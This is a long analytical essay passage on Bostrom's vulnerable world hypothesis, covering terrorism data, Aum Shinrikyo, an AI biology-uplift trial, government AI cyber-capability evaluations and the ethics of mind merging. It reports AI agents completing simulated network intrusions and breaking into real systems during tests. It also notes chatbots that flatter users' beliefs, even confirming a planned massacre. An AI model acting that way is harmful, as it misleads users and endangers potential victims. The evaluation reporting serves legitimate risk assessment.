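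## Whether technology is becoming dangerous enough to require this

The case for a world authority depends partly on how fast destructive power is spreading and whether defences are improving faster. If small groups remained unable to use Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", nobody would need to watch every laboratory on Earth.

States and small groups pose different dangers. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and at least two of them could already devastate civilisation, but they have good reasons not to. The main question about states is whether new technology weakens those reasons. A few small groups have wanted to kill nearly everybody but had no way of doing it, so the concern is whether technology will give such groups the means. Bostrom proposes different remedies for the two dangers, so evidence about one doesn't justify the remedy for the other.

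### Hanson's missing trend

Bostrom circulated his article in 2018, a year before *Global Policy* published it. Hanson replied that November in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson admired Bostrom's work and accepted that Bostrom wasn't claiming the world is vulnerable. But many people in the technology business were claiming it, saying that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of these.

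He later added a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. That is probably too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner into the Alps, killing the other 149 people on board. That would have been hard to do with the weapons of 2,000 years ago, though an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might have killed as many.

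Anders Sandberg plotted an index of how deadly weapons are in theory and found that it rose faster than exponentially until the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do, so on his figures the great increase in destructive power went to states.

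Hanson also worries that policies designed around very unlikely disasters may go wrong, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. One extreme scenario can justify more governance and another, such as a permanent world tyranny, can justify less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other.

The evidence would favour Hanson if the death toll of the deadliest attacks by small groups did not rise from decade to decade, even as dangerous tools became cheaper. The warnings would then look exaggerated. The very deadliest attacks fit this pattern so far, since nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 and no terrorist attack since then has killed as many. The evidence would favour Bostrom if the money and the number of people needed to cause a given number of deaths fell steadily, and faster than the cost of protecting the victims.

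But Bostrom is worried about a sudden jump in the danger. In his story of the easily made atomic bomb, a chart of private violence from 1932 would have shown nothing unusual. The missing data series is therefore a good answer to the claim that the danger is growing steadily, but a much weaker answer to Bostrom.

### What the records of attacks show

START, a research consortium on terrorism, lists 593 events involving violent groups or individuals outside governments between 1990 and 2024, or about 17 a year, in its *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*. In the 565 events up to 2020, chemicals killed 965 people, biological agents killed 19, and radioactive and nuclear materials killed nobody. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is more than a million times the total of 984 deaths.

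*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a lower count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only deadly one was in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists and killed five people.

According to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, the number of chemical terrorist attacks rose gradually until 2015, peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–21. The peak came while the Islamic State group (ISIS) was using chlorine and other chemicals in Iraq and Syria. The number of attacks probably depends more on politics than on technology, because it fell as ISIS declined, even though knowledge of chemistry had not been lost.

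These series are unreliable. *Changing patterns* counts 44 deaths from chemical terrorism in 52 years, while START counts 965 in 31 years. *Changing patterns* also gives 7 deaths for a sarin attack in Tokyo that other sources say killed 12 or 13. Anyone who takes up Hanson's challenge must first decide what to count.

A quiet record also proves less than it seems to. No attack in the START data up to 2020 killed as many as a thousand people. If the chance of such an attack is p in every year, the chance of avoiding one for n years is

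(1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance of such an attack, p, is 2 per cent, the chance of 31 years without one is 53 per cent, so the record is consistent with that rate. At the same rate, the chance of at least one attack within a century is 87 per cent. Even if the yearly chance were 9 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 31 years without an attack. These figures assume that the danger isn't growing.

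### Who would want to do it

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) calculates that terrorists of all kinds carried out about 10,600 attacks a year from 2010 to 2019, or one for every 700,000 people. In Western countries the rate was about one for every 3 million. Most attacks killed nobody, and groups with political aims, such as the IRA, did not want to kill everyone. Attempts to end humanity must therefore be far rarer than terrorism in general.

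This doesn't refute Bostrom's guess, which is about what people would do if they could. Most of his 8,000 or so destroyers might never attempt anything while success looks impossible, so no database of attacks would include them.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to destroy humanity. They describe three beliefs that could lead a whole group to want this. Some religious and other sects believe the corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists think other species would be better off without humans, and one group, RISE, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Utilitarians who care only about reducing suffering could also conclude that all life should end, because the dead don't suffer.

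*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) includes people who hold this last view among the possible threats to human survival as weapons become more accessible. Kallenborn and Ackerman have found no group that has adopted the view.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates would-be destroyers who want human extinction from those who would settle for killing a large part of the population, wrecking civilisation or starting an apocalyptic war. Any of these outcomes could meet Bostrom's threshold, so counting only the people who want extinction would give too low a number for his purposes.

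The danger depends heavily on how many people an attack requires. A lone attacker needs only his own reasons, however strange. A group must share a belief that justifies killing nearly everybody, and few beliefs do. Each extra member might also lose his nerve and talk. Technology that reduced the necessary team from ten people to one would therefore increase the number of potential attackers by much more than tenfold.

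### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the turning point was probably the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

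By 1995 the Aum cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions on weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and injuring thousands.

It had first tried biological weapons, which harmed no one as far as anyone knows. Members released large quantities of material near government buildings and military bases, and nobody noticed an attack. Some accidentally exposed themselves and stayed well.

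Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied the cult's methods, and their project interviewed members in prison. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as explaining that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's chief biologist had no such experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks the programme would have failed at several later stages even if the biologist had succeeded at the first.

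Both sides can use this case. Aum was rich and had thousands of members and years to work, yet it couldn't do what people often imagine one angry student doing. But it was also remarkably incompetent. Its members searched Nikola Tesla's archive for plans of an earthquake machine and tended to lose interest in projects when they became difficult. Bleek warns that a later group might be more competent, and notes that repeated failure didn't discourage Aum.

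The Japanese police had several chances to stop Aum without a High-tech Panopticon. Members had already murdered a lawyer who represented families opposed to the cult, along with his wife and baby son. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Better use of ordinary police powers might have been enough to prevent that attack, at least by an organisation this large and conspicuous.

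### Others who tried

Al-Qaeda did worse. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) explains that the group gave its biological programme to a man whose experience consisted of testing blood and urine for the Malaysian army. The group also paid a trained microbiologist to obtain what it needed, but he failed. ISIS had a large income and controlled Mosul, where it could work undisturbed, but the mustard gas it made was of poor quality and caused few injuries and no reported deaths.

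Leitenberg judged the terrorist threat to be very low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He complained that planners of official exercises assumed terrorists already had an excellent weapon and didn't ask who could have made it.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are his important exception. He attributes them, as the FBI did, to a highly trained researcher at America's leading biological defence laboratory, who did alone what an organisation of thousands could not. For now, checks on a few thousand specialists may therefore achieve more than watching billions of amateurs.

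That could change if skill became less necessary. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that student teams now enter biological engineering competitions with work that only experienced laboratory staff could have done several years earlier. They still consider the likelihood that terrorists will cause an existential catastrophe "extremely low" in the near to medium term, but they caution that the groups that failed may not resemble one that would succeed.

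### A trial of AI in the laboratory

Aum lacked practical skill, so it matters whether an AI model can supply it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions.

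All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
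| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The AI group instead did slightly worse, but the difference means very little, because two more successes would have put that group ahead. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

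Hong and colleagues therefore made a second estimate after the trial by combining results from all the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. People with AI also got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

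The models gave good step-by-step instructions but were often wrong about which materials to use, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits Danzig's explanation of Aum's failure, since a video can show how a practised person does something.

The trial can't establish a worst case, as Hong and colleagues say. It tested novices using models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist could spot the wrong answers and make better use of the right ones, and the anthrax letters suggest that trained people are the greater worry. But a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided, and then combine all the separate tasks.

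Governments take the possibility seriously. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years in fields that include biology and chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, calls the results the most robust public evidence from any government body of how quickly frontier AI is advancing. But the speed of AI progress is only part of the biological risk. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests before the trial, yet the people using them in the trial still mostly failed at the lab work.

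### AI and computer attacks

Capability is rising much faster in hacking, which requires no physical work. AISI tests AI models on hacking tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the length of task that the best models complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was 8 months. The new estimate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with nearly threefold under the old one.

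Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of those would take an expert eight hours or more.

The institute also runs longer simulated attacks on small company networks. One takes 32 steps, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show how it would do against a well-guarded target. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

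Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and AISI reports that some are already doing so. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. To kill a billion people, a computer attack would have to do something much worse than steal files or shut down a company, most plausibly start a nuclear war.

### Whether technology is pushing states towards war

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider how terrorists might end civilisation. A small group could never build enough nuclear weapons to do so, but it might trick a state into using its own. It could make a warning system show missiles that weren't there, or commit an atrocity and leave evidence that pointed to a rival country. The plot would be very unreliable, because it would need a tense crisis and leaders who reacted as the plotters hoped. Reliable warning systems and direct lines between a few governments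 would offer some protection, and neither requires a world government.

The evidence that states are coming under more pressure to attack is mixed. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. That makes a war less destructive but not necessarily less likely, because a state could still become able to strike first without facing retaliation. Better sensors might one day find submarines, and AI might help an attacker disable the systems that pass on a launch order. AISI's simulations don't show that AI could do this, because nuclear command systems are among the best protected in the world.

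With other weapons, technology doesn't seem to be the main problem. Leitenberg reports that American intelligence had reduced its estimate of countries with biological weapons programmes to perhaps six. But Syria used sarin repeatedly in its civil war, and Russia protected it at the United Nations. German chemists discovered sarin in the 1930s, so new technology didn't cause these attacks. The treaty against chemical weapons failed because a great power didn't want it enforced. This supports Bostrom's view that global governance is weak, but it isn't evidence that a black ball is coming.

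### What would settle the matter

AI systems are clearly getting better at breaking into computers, and they may already give beginners modest help with laboratory work. This falls short of showing that devastation would happen by default, as Bostrom's hypothesis requires. No number of years without a catastrophe could refute the hypothesis either, because the dangerous capabilities need only arrive "at some point" for it to be true. People can, however, find out whether those capabilities are likely to arrive soon.

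In biology, a larger trial would help most. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, the trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI, using the usual formula and a one-sided 5 per cent test. It should use current models and include trained biologists as well as beginners. If one trained person with AI could regularly finish work that used to take a team, Bostrom's case for preventive policing would become much stronger. Hanson's doubts would look justified for some years if trained people using AI kept failing at the same practical steps.

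In computing, AISI is adding active defences to its simulations. If the newest attacking models succeed more often each year against networks defended by equally new models, attack is improving faster than defence.

Someone could also compile the data series Hanson asked for. For each decade, it would record the fewest people and the least money that had been enough to kill a hundred people in one attack, and the same figures for a thousand. A steady fall in either the people or the money required would be a warning, even if total deaths stayed low.

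For states, the best evidence would be a change in how they keep their nuclear weapons. A government that no longer expected its weapons to survive a first strike would probably put more of them on alert, spread them out more, or let machines make part of the decision to launch. It would keep its reasons secret, but other countries' satellites could see some of the preparations.

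## Whether minds can be merged and what would become of the people

Merging minds can protect people from dangerous technology only if it is possible, and so far researchers have passed only a few very simple signals from one human brain to another. To protect people, a merger would also have to give them the same aims, which better equipment might not achieve.

### Signals from one brain to another

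In one of the earliest experiments, in 2013, a team at Duke University put electrodes into the brains of pairs of rats. One rat pressed whichever of two levers a light indicated. The equipment turned that rat's brain activity into electrical pulses in the brain of the other rat, which had no light. The second rat chose the correct lever up to about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

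Experiments with pairs of people followed in 2014, using equipment outside the skull. At the University of Washington, one participant watched a computer game and imagined moving his hand when he wanted to fire a cannon. Electrodes on his scalp detected this by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. A magnetic coil then stimulated the brain of a partner who couldn't see the game, making the partner's hand jerk and press the fire button. Participants could send only the message "fire", and the accuracy of the three pairs ranged from 25 to 83 per cent.

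Another team sent greetings from India to France that year. The sender imagined moving his hands for a 1 and his feet for a 0, and a coil made the receiver see a flash of light for each 1. A four-letter word such as *hola* needed 20 bits, which the team repeated seven times to guard against errors. At about two bits a minute, sending the word took over an hour. In a similar test between Spain and France, about 15 per cent of the bits arrived wrong.

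BrainNet, presented in 2019, linked three people in a task resembling the video game Tetris (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, *Merging Minds*, 2023). Two senders could see the screen and decided whether a falling block should be rotated. Magnetic pulses delivered each sender's answer, a single yes or no, to a receiver who couldn't see the screen and who made the final choice through EEG. The senders then saw the choice and had one chance to correct it. Five groups averaged about 81 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing.

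The most striking "brainet", a network of linked animal brains, used three monkeys. Together they had to move a marker to the right place in three dimensions, but each monkey controlled only two of the dimensions. All three got a treat when they succeeded. As Lyreskog and colleagues point out, none of the monkeys knew the others existed.

The monkeys worked together because the task rewarded all of them at once. The link didn't give any monkey a new aim, and it might have been useless if one of them had wanted the marker somewhere else. A direct link can also serve only one side. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu cite a 2019 experiment in which a person steered a rat through a wireless brain-to-brain interface, which is closer to remote control than to merging.

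### What implants can do now

Electrodes inside the skull give a much clearer signal than EEG. The best-known implant, Neuralink's N1, has 1,024 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The company had 21 trial participants by late January 2026, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) lists trials in four countries. No health authority has approved the device for general use. Neuralink calls its product Telepathy, but it connects a paralysed person to a computer or a robotic arm, not to another person.

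In October 2026, Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reported that one Neuralink participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous record of 10.39. The rate measures how quickly and accurately a person selects targets on a screen. According to Neuralink, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10.

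Academic groups have concentrated on restoring speech and typing. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes one system that predicts letters from attempted finger movements. Its faster user got only 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, claims a much higher data rate in *Think Fast*, but it designed the benchmark itself.

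| System | What it decodes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Cursor control | 11.32 bits per second |
| Neuralink | Imagined finger movements | Up to 40 words per minute |
| Academic typing implant | Attempted finger movements | Up to 22 words per minute |
| Two academic speech decoders (2023) | Attempted speech | 62 and 78 words per minute |
| Paradromics | Company benchmark | Over 200 bits per second |

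Laboratories use different tasks and counting methods, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The Paradromics figure also doesn't show that a person could express intentions at 200 bits per second.

Every system in the table only reads signals from a brain. A merger would also have to write signals into another brain, which in the human experiments produced a flash of light or a twitch. Two people with today's implants could send each other text messages by thought, but they would have to read the messages or hear them read aloud.

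Reading signals from even one brain is hard because the signals drift. Neuralink's participants spent an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their implants. The company says that training software on over 50,000 hours of recordings has cut this to about ten minutes a week for some participants. A link between two people would have to adjust for drift in both brains, and the two people may store the same memory in quite different patterns.

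### Why counting fibres is not enough

The corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, joins the two halves of a human brain. If making two brains work as one requires a connection of that size, Neuralink's implant falls far short, with about one electrode for every 200,000 of those fibres.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the number of connections doesn't determine how well two brains would work together. Even data rates don't closely match the number of connections. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* quotes Elon Musk as saying that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes, or about 100 to 150, worked in the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh. Yet Musk claimed a record for cursor control. The faster of the two academic speech decoders used 253 electrodes, all resting on the surface of the brain.

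People born without a corpus callosum are better evidence. Zohny and Savulescu note that these people have relatively few problems because their brains learn to use other pathways. The result depends partly on where the connections run and whether the brain developed with them. Two adults joined by 200 million artificial fibres might get only noise until their brains learned what the signals meant, if they ever did.

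A faster channel also doesn't help much if people have little to send through it. According to Paradromics, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour, from typing to playing games, carries only about 10 bits per second. If they are right, implants already transmit deliberate choices about as fast as people can make them. A closer union would have to carry things people don't normally express, such as raw sensations, half-formed thoughts and the reasons they want things. Nobody yet knows how to find most of this in one brain, let alone deliver it to another.

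### A shared extension of the brain

The Finnish researchers Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed a way around some of these problems in 2012. Their plan depends on an exocortex, or artificial extension of the brain, and would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons connect an exocortex to one person's brain.
2. The brain learns to use it. Sotala and Valpola think this is possible because the cortex is adaptable and its different areas seem to learn in similar ways. An artificial area that learned in the same way could then fit in among them.
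3. Some of the person's memories and habits of thought come to depend on the exocortex. As the biological brain ages, more of the personality moves over.
4. Engineers connect one person's exocortex to another's. This should be easier than joining two living brains, because both sides of the new connection are artificial.
5. The two systems learn to interpret each other. The result might be better communication, shared memories or, at the extreme, a single mind.

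The plan relies on learning to handle the hardest part, translating between two brains, so no engineer would need to know which pattern stood for which memory. But it assumes a device that nobody has built, and neuroscientists disagree about how alike the areas of the cortex are.

Step 5 also has a problem that better engineering might not solve. The parts of one brain learn to cooperate because they run one body and are affected by the same consequences. Two merged people would still have two bodies, perhaps in different countries. Zohny and Savulescu suspect that a fully merged pair might be unable to find their way around at all. The two halves of the system could easily learn to ignore each other when their bodies needed different things, much as people learn to ignore background noise. Shared rewards might prevent this, but someone would have to set them up.

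Sotala and Valpola compare a complete merger of minds to a split-brain operation in reverse. Split-brain patients offer some of the best evidence about what a merger might be like.

### Split-brain patients and the Hogan twins

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, usually to control severe epilepsy. In a typical experiment afterwards, researchers show a word only to the right half of the patient's brain. The patient says he saw nothing, because the left half usually controls speech. Yet his left hand, which the right half controls, picks out the object the word names. If researchers ask why he chose it, he may invent a reason.

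In one case directly relevant to motives, researchers asked each half of a boy's brain what he wanted to be when he grew up. The left half chose draughtsman and the right half chose racing driver.

Split-brain experiments show that cutting the connections between the brain's hemispheres can leave two sources of behaviour in one head, each lacking information that the other has. Many philosophers conclude that there are also two streams of experience, although others disagree. The experiments don't show that connecting two separate brains would produce one stream, because the halves of a split brain worked together for years before the operation and still share a body and a brainstem.

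They also suggest a reason to distrust a merged mind's account of itself. The patient's speaking half gave a confident but wrong explanation of the other half's choice. Zohny and Savulescu raise the possibility that a merged pair might also have two streams of consciousness, only one of which could report anything. A merged humanity might sincerely report that everyone agreed when some members did not.

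Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins born with a bridge between their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. Each twin can report what the other's eyes see, point to where someone has touched the other's body, and move some of the other's limbs. They react together to pain. They also say they can talk to each other silently, but Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of that claim.

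This is the best available evidence that two people can share sensations, but no measurement can settle whether they share one experience or have two similar ones. The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that they do share some conscious experience, based on what is known about where the brain processes particular sensations.

But sharing hasn't made them one person. Krista dislikes some foods Tatiana eats, and reacts when Tatiana eats them. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, the twins have a good deal of phenomenal unity but much less of the rational unity that a protective merger would need. Their case is also weak evidence about adults whose minds have been separate for decades, since the twins' brains developed around the connection.

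### Acting as one without agreeing

Lyreskog and colleagues sort technologies that might join people's thinking by how directly they act on the brain and how many directions information flows in.

| Kind | Link to the brain | Flow of information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiMind | Indirect | Limited | A group chat |
| UniMind | Direct | Between a few people, often one way | BrainNet |
| NetMind | Indirect | Among many people | Software that combines thousands of judgements into one decision |
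| MacroMind | Direct | Among many people in all directions | None yet |

UniMinds and MacroMinds could be weak, if people only collaborate, or strong, if a new joint being appears. Only an enormous, strong MacroMind would fit the plan to protect humanity by merging human minds.

Their main argument concerns what makes an action collective. The philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account requires participants to intend to act together, to fit their plans to one another's, and to know that the others are doing the same. The three monkeys met none of these conditions, yet it is natural to say that they solved the task together. In *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us*, a blog post about the research, Lyreskog adds that participants might not even know whether they were working with a person or a computer.

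This is a problem for anyone who wants to merge minds for safety, because a network could act as one very well while its members still wanted different things. Its smooth performance would not show that their dangerous desires had gone. In a NetMind of thousands, the software that combined members' judgements might be so complicated that none of them understood why the group had made a decision. A few people might also receive all the information while the rest only sent it.

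### Whether anyone would survive

In 2021 Danaher and fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm debated in a joint article whether people should use technology to merge minds. Danaher was in favour and Nyholm was sceptical. Danaher and Petersen had already argued that a hivemind could be desirable. Danaher gives moral weight to shared experience in itself, whereas Lyreskog and colleagues think it is an open question whether a merged mind that feels united differs morally from one that doesn't. A sceptic can point out that promising, forgiving and being grateful all seem to need another person.

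Much depends on whether the people who merge would still exist afterwards. Zohny and Savulescu use Derek Parfit's ideas of connectedness and continuity. *Connectedness* is the direct link between a person at two times, such as remembering last week or carrying out an intention formed then. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links. An old woman may remember almost nothing of being five, but she is continuous with that child because a chain of links runs through the years between.

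Zohny and Savulescu call a completely merged pair a "singular duo". If two people merged suddenly, the result might be continuous with both but only weakly connected to either, which they regard as a kind of death. If the two merged slowly, each might keep enough direct links from one month to the next to survive.

Even a slow merger raises a logical problem. If Ann and Ben both survive as the merged mind, they are now the same person, though they were two people before. So either neither survived, or only one did, or surviving in the way that matters doesn't require being the same person. Parfit took the last view. He thought that connectedness and continuity are what people have reason to care about, and that connectedness comes in degrees.

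On Parfit's view, the size of the merger makes a big difference. If Ann merged with one other person, perhaps half of the resulting mind's memories and aims would be hers. In a merger of a billion people, her memories might all survive, but they would be a billionth of the whole, and her wishes would hardly affect what the merged mind did.

The depth of the merger creates a similar conflict for the safety plan. People could more easily survive a loose merger because it would leave their characters and aims mostly intact, but that includes the aims of a would-be mass murderer. To be safe, the merger would have to overwrite or overrule what he cares about most. It would do the same to everyone else, and the more reliably it removed dangerous motives, the weaker the case would be that anyone had survived.

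### Consent that may not last

Like Danaher and Petersen, Zohny and Savulescu compare the most drastic mergers to voluntary euthanasia. But someone who chooses euthanasia knows roughly what he is giving up and that nothing follows it, at least in this life, whereas a person who merges would be choosing a future with values he doesn't yet have.

To choose rationally is normally to pursue what one thinks good. If merging changes what a person thinks good, he has to decide by his old values or his new ones, which may lead to different choices. Zohny and Savulescu mention a more pessimistic view, that nobody can be well enough informed to choose such a change rationally. That seems too strong, since people have children and emigrate without knowing how it will change them. But most of them can still recognise themselves afterwards, and some can change course.

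An advance directive might help. In this document, a person says what should happen if he later can't decide for himself, and he could tell doctors to end the merger if his core values changed. But Zohny and Savulescu describe a case that shows the weakness of the idea. A woman with Parkinson's disease agrees to have electrodes put in her brain, on the written condition that they preserve her personality. Her tremors improve, but she becomes more impulsive and takes up new interests. Doctors find an adjustment that might restore her old personality, but she refuses it because she likes the new one. It isn't clear whether they should follow her directive or her current wishes.

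If people merged by small steps, each step might give others some influence over the decision to take the next one. Zohny and Savulescu imagine Sarah, who exchanges signals with her partner through headbands that can also stimulate the brain. Whenever she starts to doubt the relationship, he secretly stimulates areas that affect attachment and risk-taking, and she believes the resulting feelings are her own. If he then proposed a deeper link, her agreement would count for little as consent.

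They suggest that the law could require manufacturers to show users exactly how a partner was using the device. Such a record might make abuse easier to prove than it is in an ordinary relationship, unless the partner hacked the software. It would work best before a deep merger, while Sarah was still a separate person who could read it.

None of these safeguards would make consent free in a merger that nobody could refuse.

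### Whether a member could leave

Zohny and Savulescu think that separating a merged pair might well be justified if one member wanted a "divorce", because it is unclear why anybody should have to share their experiences. Doctors would still have to consider the interests of the partner who wanted to stay merged, as they do with conjoined twins who disagree. For a loosely joined pair, the ordinary principles of medical ethics seem enough.

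Leaving a deep merger may be more like an amputation than like taking off a headband. If some memories need both brains, or a shared exocortex holds them, a departing member would lose them. He might be left with gaps that his own brain could no longer fill, and with fragments of other people's memories. He might also be unable to ask to leave. Zohny and Savulescu worry about members being "locked out", so that one mind dominates everything the merged pair says and does. The other would be like the silent half of a split brain, with wishes it could not express.

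Even a merger that was regularly reversed would raise hard questions. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a singular duo, a merged mind that separates into the two original people for a few hours every week. The duo wants to take antidepressants, but the two people don't. The duo has a claim to decide because it exists for most of the week, while the two people have a claim because they existed first and their bodies would take the drugs. Zohny and Savulescu think the conflict would have to be settled by weighing the autonomy of all three, partly in light of the social customs that had developed by then.

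Leaving a merged mind also makes it hard to assign blame. If two people merged, committed a crime and separated, Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether both are guilty, whether they are equally guilty, or whether the culprit has ceased to exist. They suggest that the answer depends on whether the merger is reversible. A merged mind that nobody can separate has to count as one large individual. If the members do separate, they could be responsible as a group, perhaps only for what they intended or could have foreseen when they joined.

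The rule would work for a pair, but members might join and leave a large merger constantly. Lyreskog and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one until philosophers disputed whether it was the same ship. Someone who joined last week presumably isn't to blame for what the merged mind decided last year, and a criminal might leave to avoid blame.

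### Merging with machines to keep up with AI

People in the technology industry usually use "merging" to mean joining humans to computers, rather than to each other, so that humans can keep up with AI. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and Vance's *The Merge* reports Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to use ultrasound and engineered molecules to reach more of the brain than electrodes can.

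Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* links the argument to world government. It argues that any firm limit on AI would require governments to police software everywhere or put all the world's AI data centres under a global institution, and predicts that they will do neither, at least for now. People would then face a flood of information and invention, and the essay argues that enhancing their brains is probably the only way to cope with it. This need not involve surgery, since headphones or glasses that monitor brain activity, or even just a better way of using a computer, might be enough.

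The argument is weaker than it looks, because a faster connection doesn't make a person think faster. If Zheng and Meister are right about the 10 bits per second, an implant could spare a person from moving his hand, but he would still take as long to decide what to do. Business Today reports that Neuralink is already testing a feature that lets a user think "Hey Neuralink" to summon an AI agent, Musk's Grok, which then does the work. As such agents improve, the person would contribute a smaller share of the work, however good the link.

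This kind of merging would also leave human motives as varied as before. Hyperdimensional hopes for this variety, with a great diversity of outcomes and a right not to merge at all, but doubts that markets alone would preserve that right.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes something between the two kinds of merger. She argues that people are becoming "nodes" in planet-wide AI systems that they both inform and learn from. A phone is enough to take part, without an implant. If everyone consulted the same system, it might gradually make their beliefs and even their aims more alike.

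Today's chatbots may have the opposite effect. Schneider notes that they tend to tell users what they already believe, because users prefer this and companies train the models on users' feedback. A chatbot could therefore confirm a man's reasons for a massacre he is planning. A company could instead train its chatbot to change his mind and other people's, but their aims would then converge on whatever the company had chosen.

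## How a world government could come about and whether it would work

Nobody can merge human minds yet, so a single authority that protected people from dangerous technology in the next few decades would probably have to be a world government. States could agree to create one, or they could gradually form a federation that covered the Earth. One state could also come to dominate all the others, or the people who controlled the first very powerful AI might become too strong for anyone to refuse.

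### The Baruch Plan

Great powers came closest to an agreement of this kind in 1946, when they discussed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission that January, and the American government asked a board of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, what to propose to the commission. The board's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, recommended an Atomic Development Authority.

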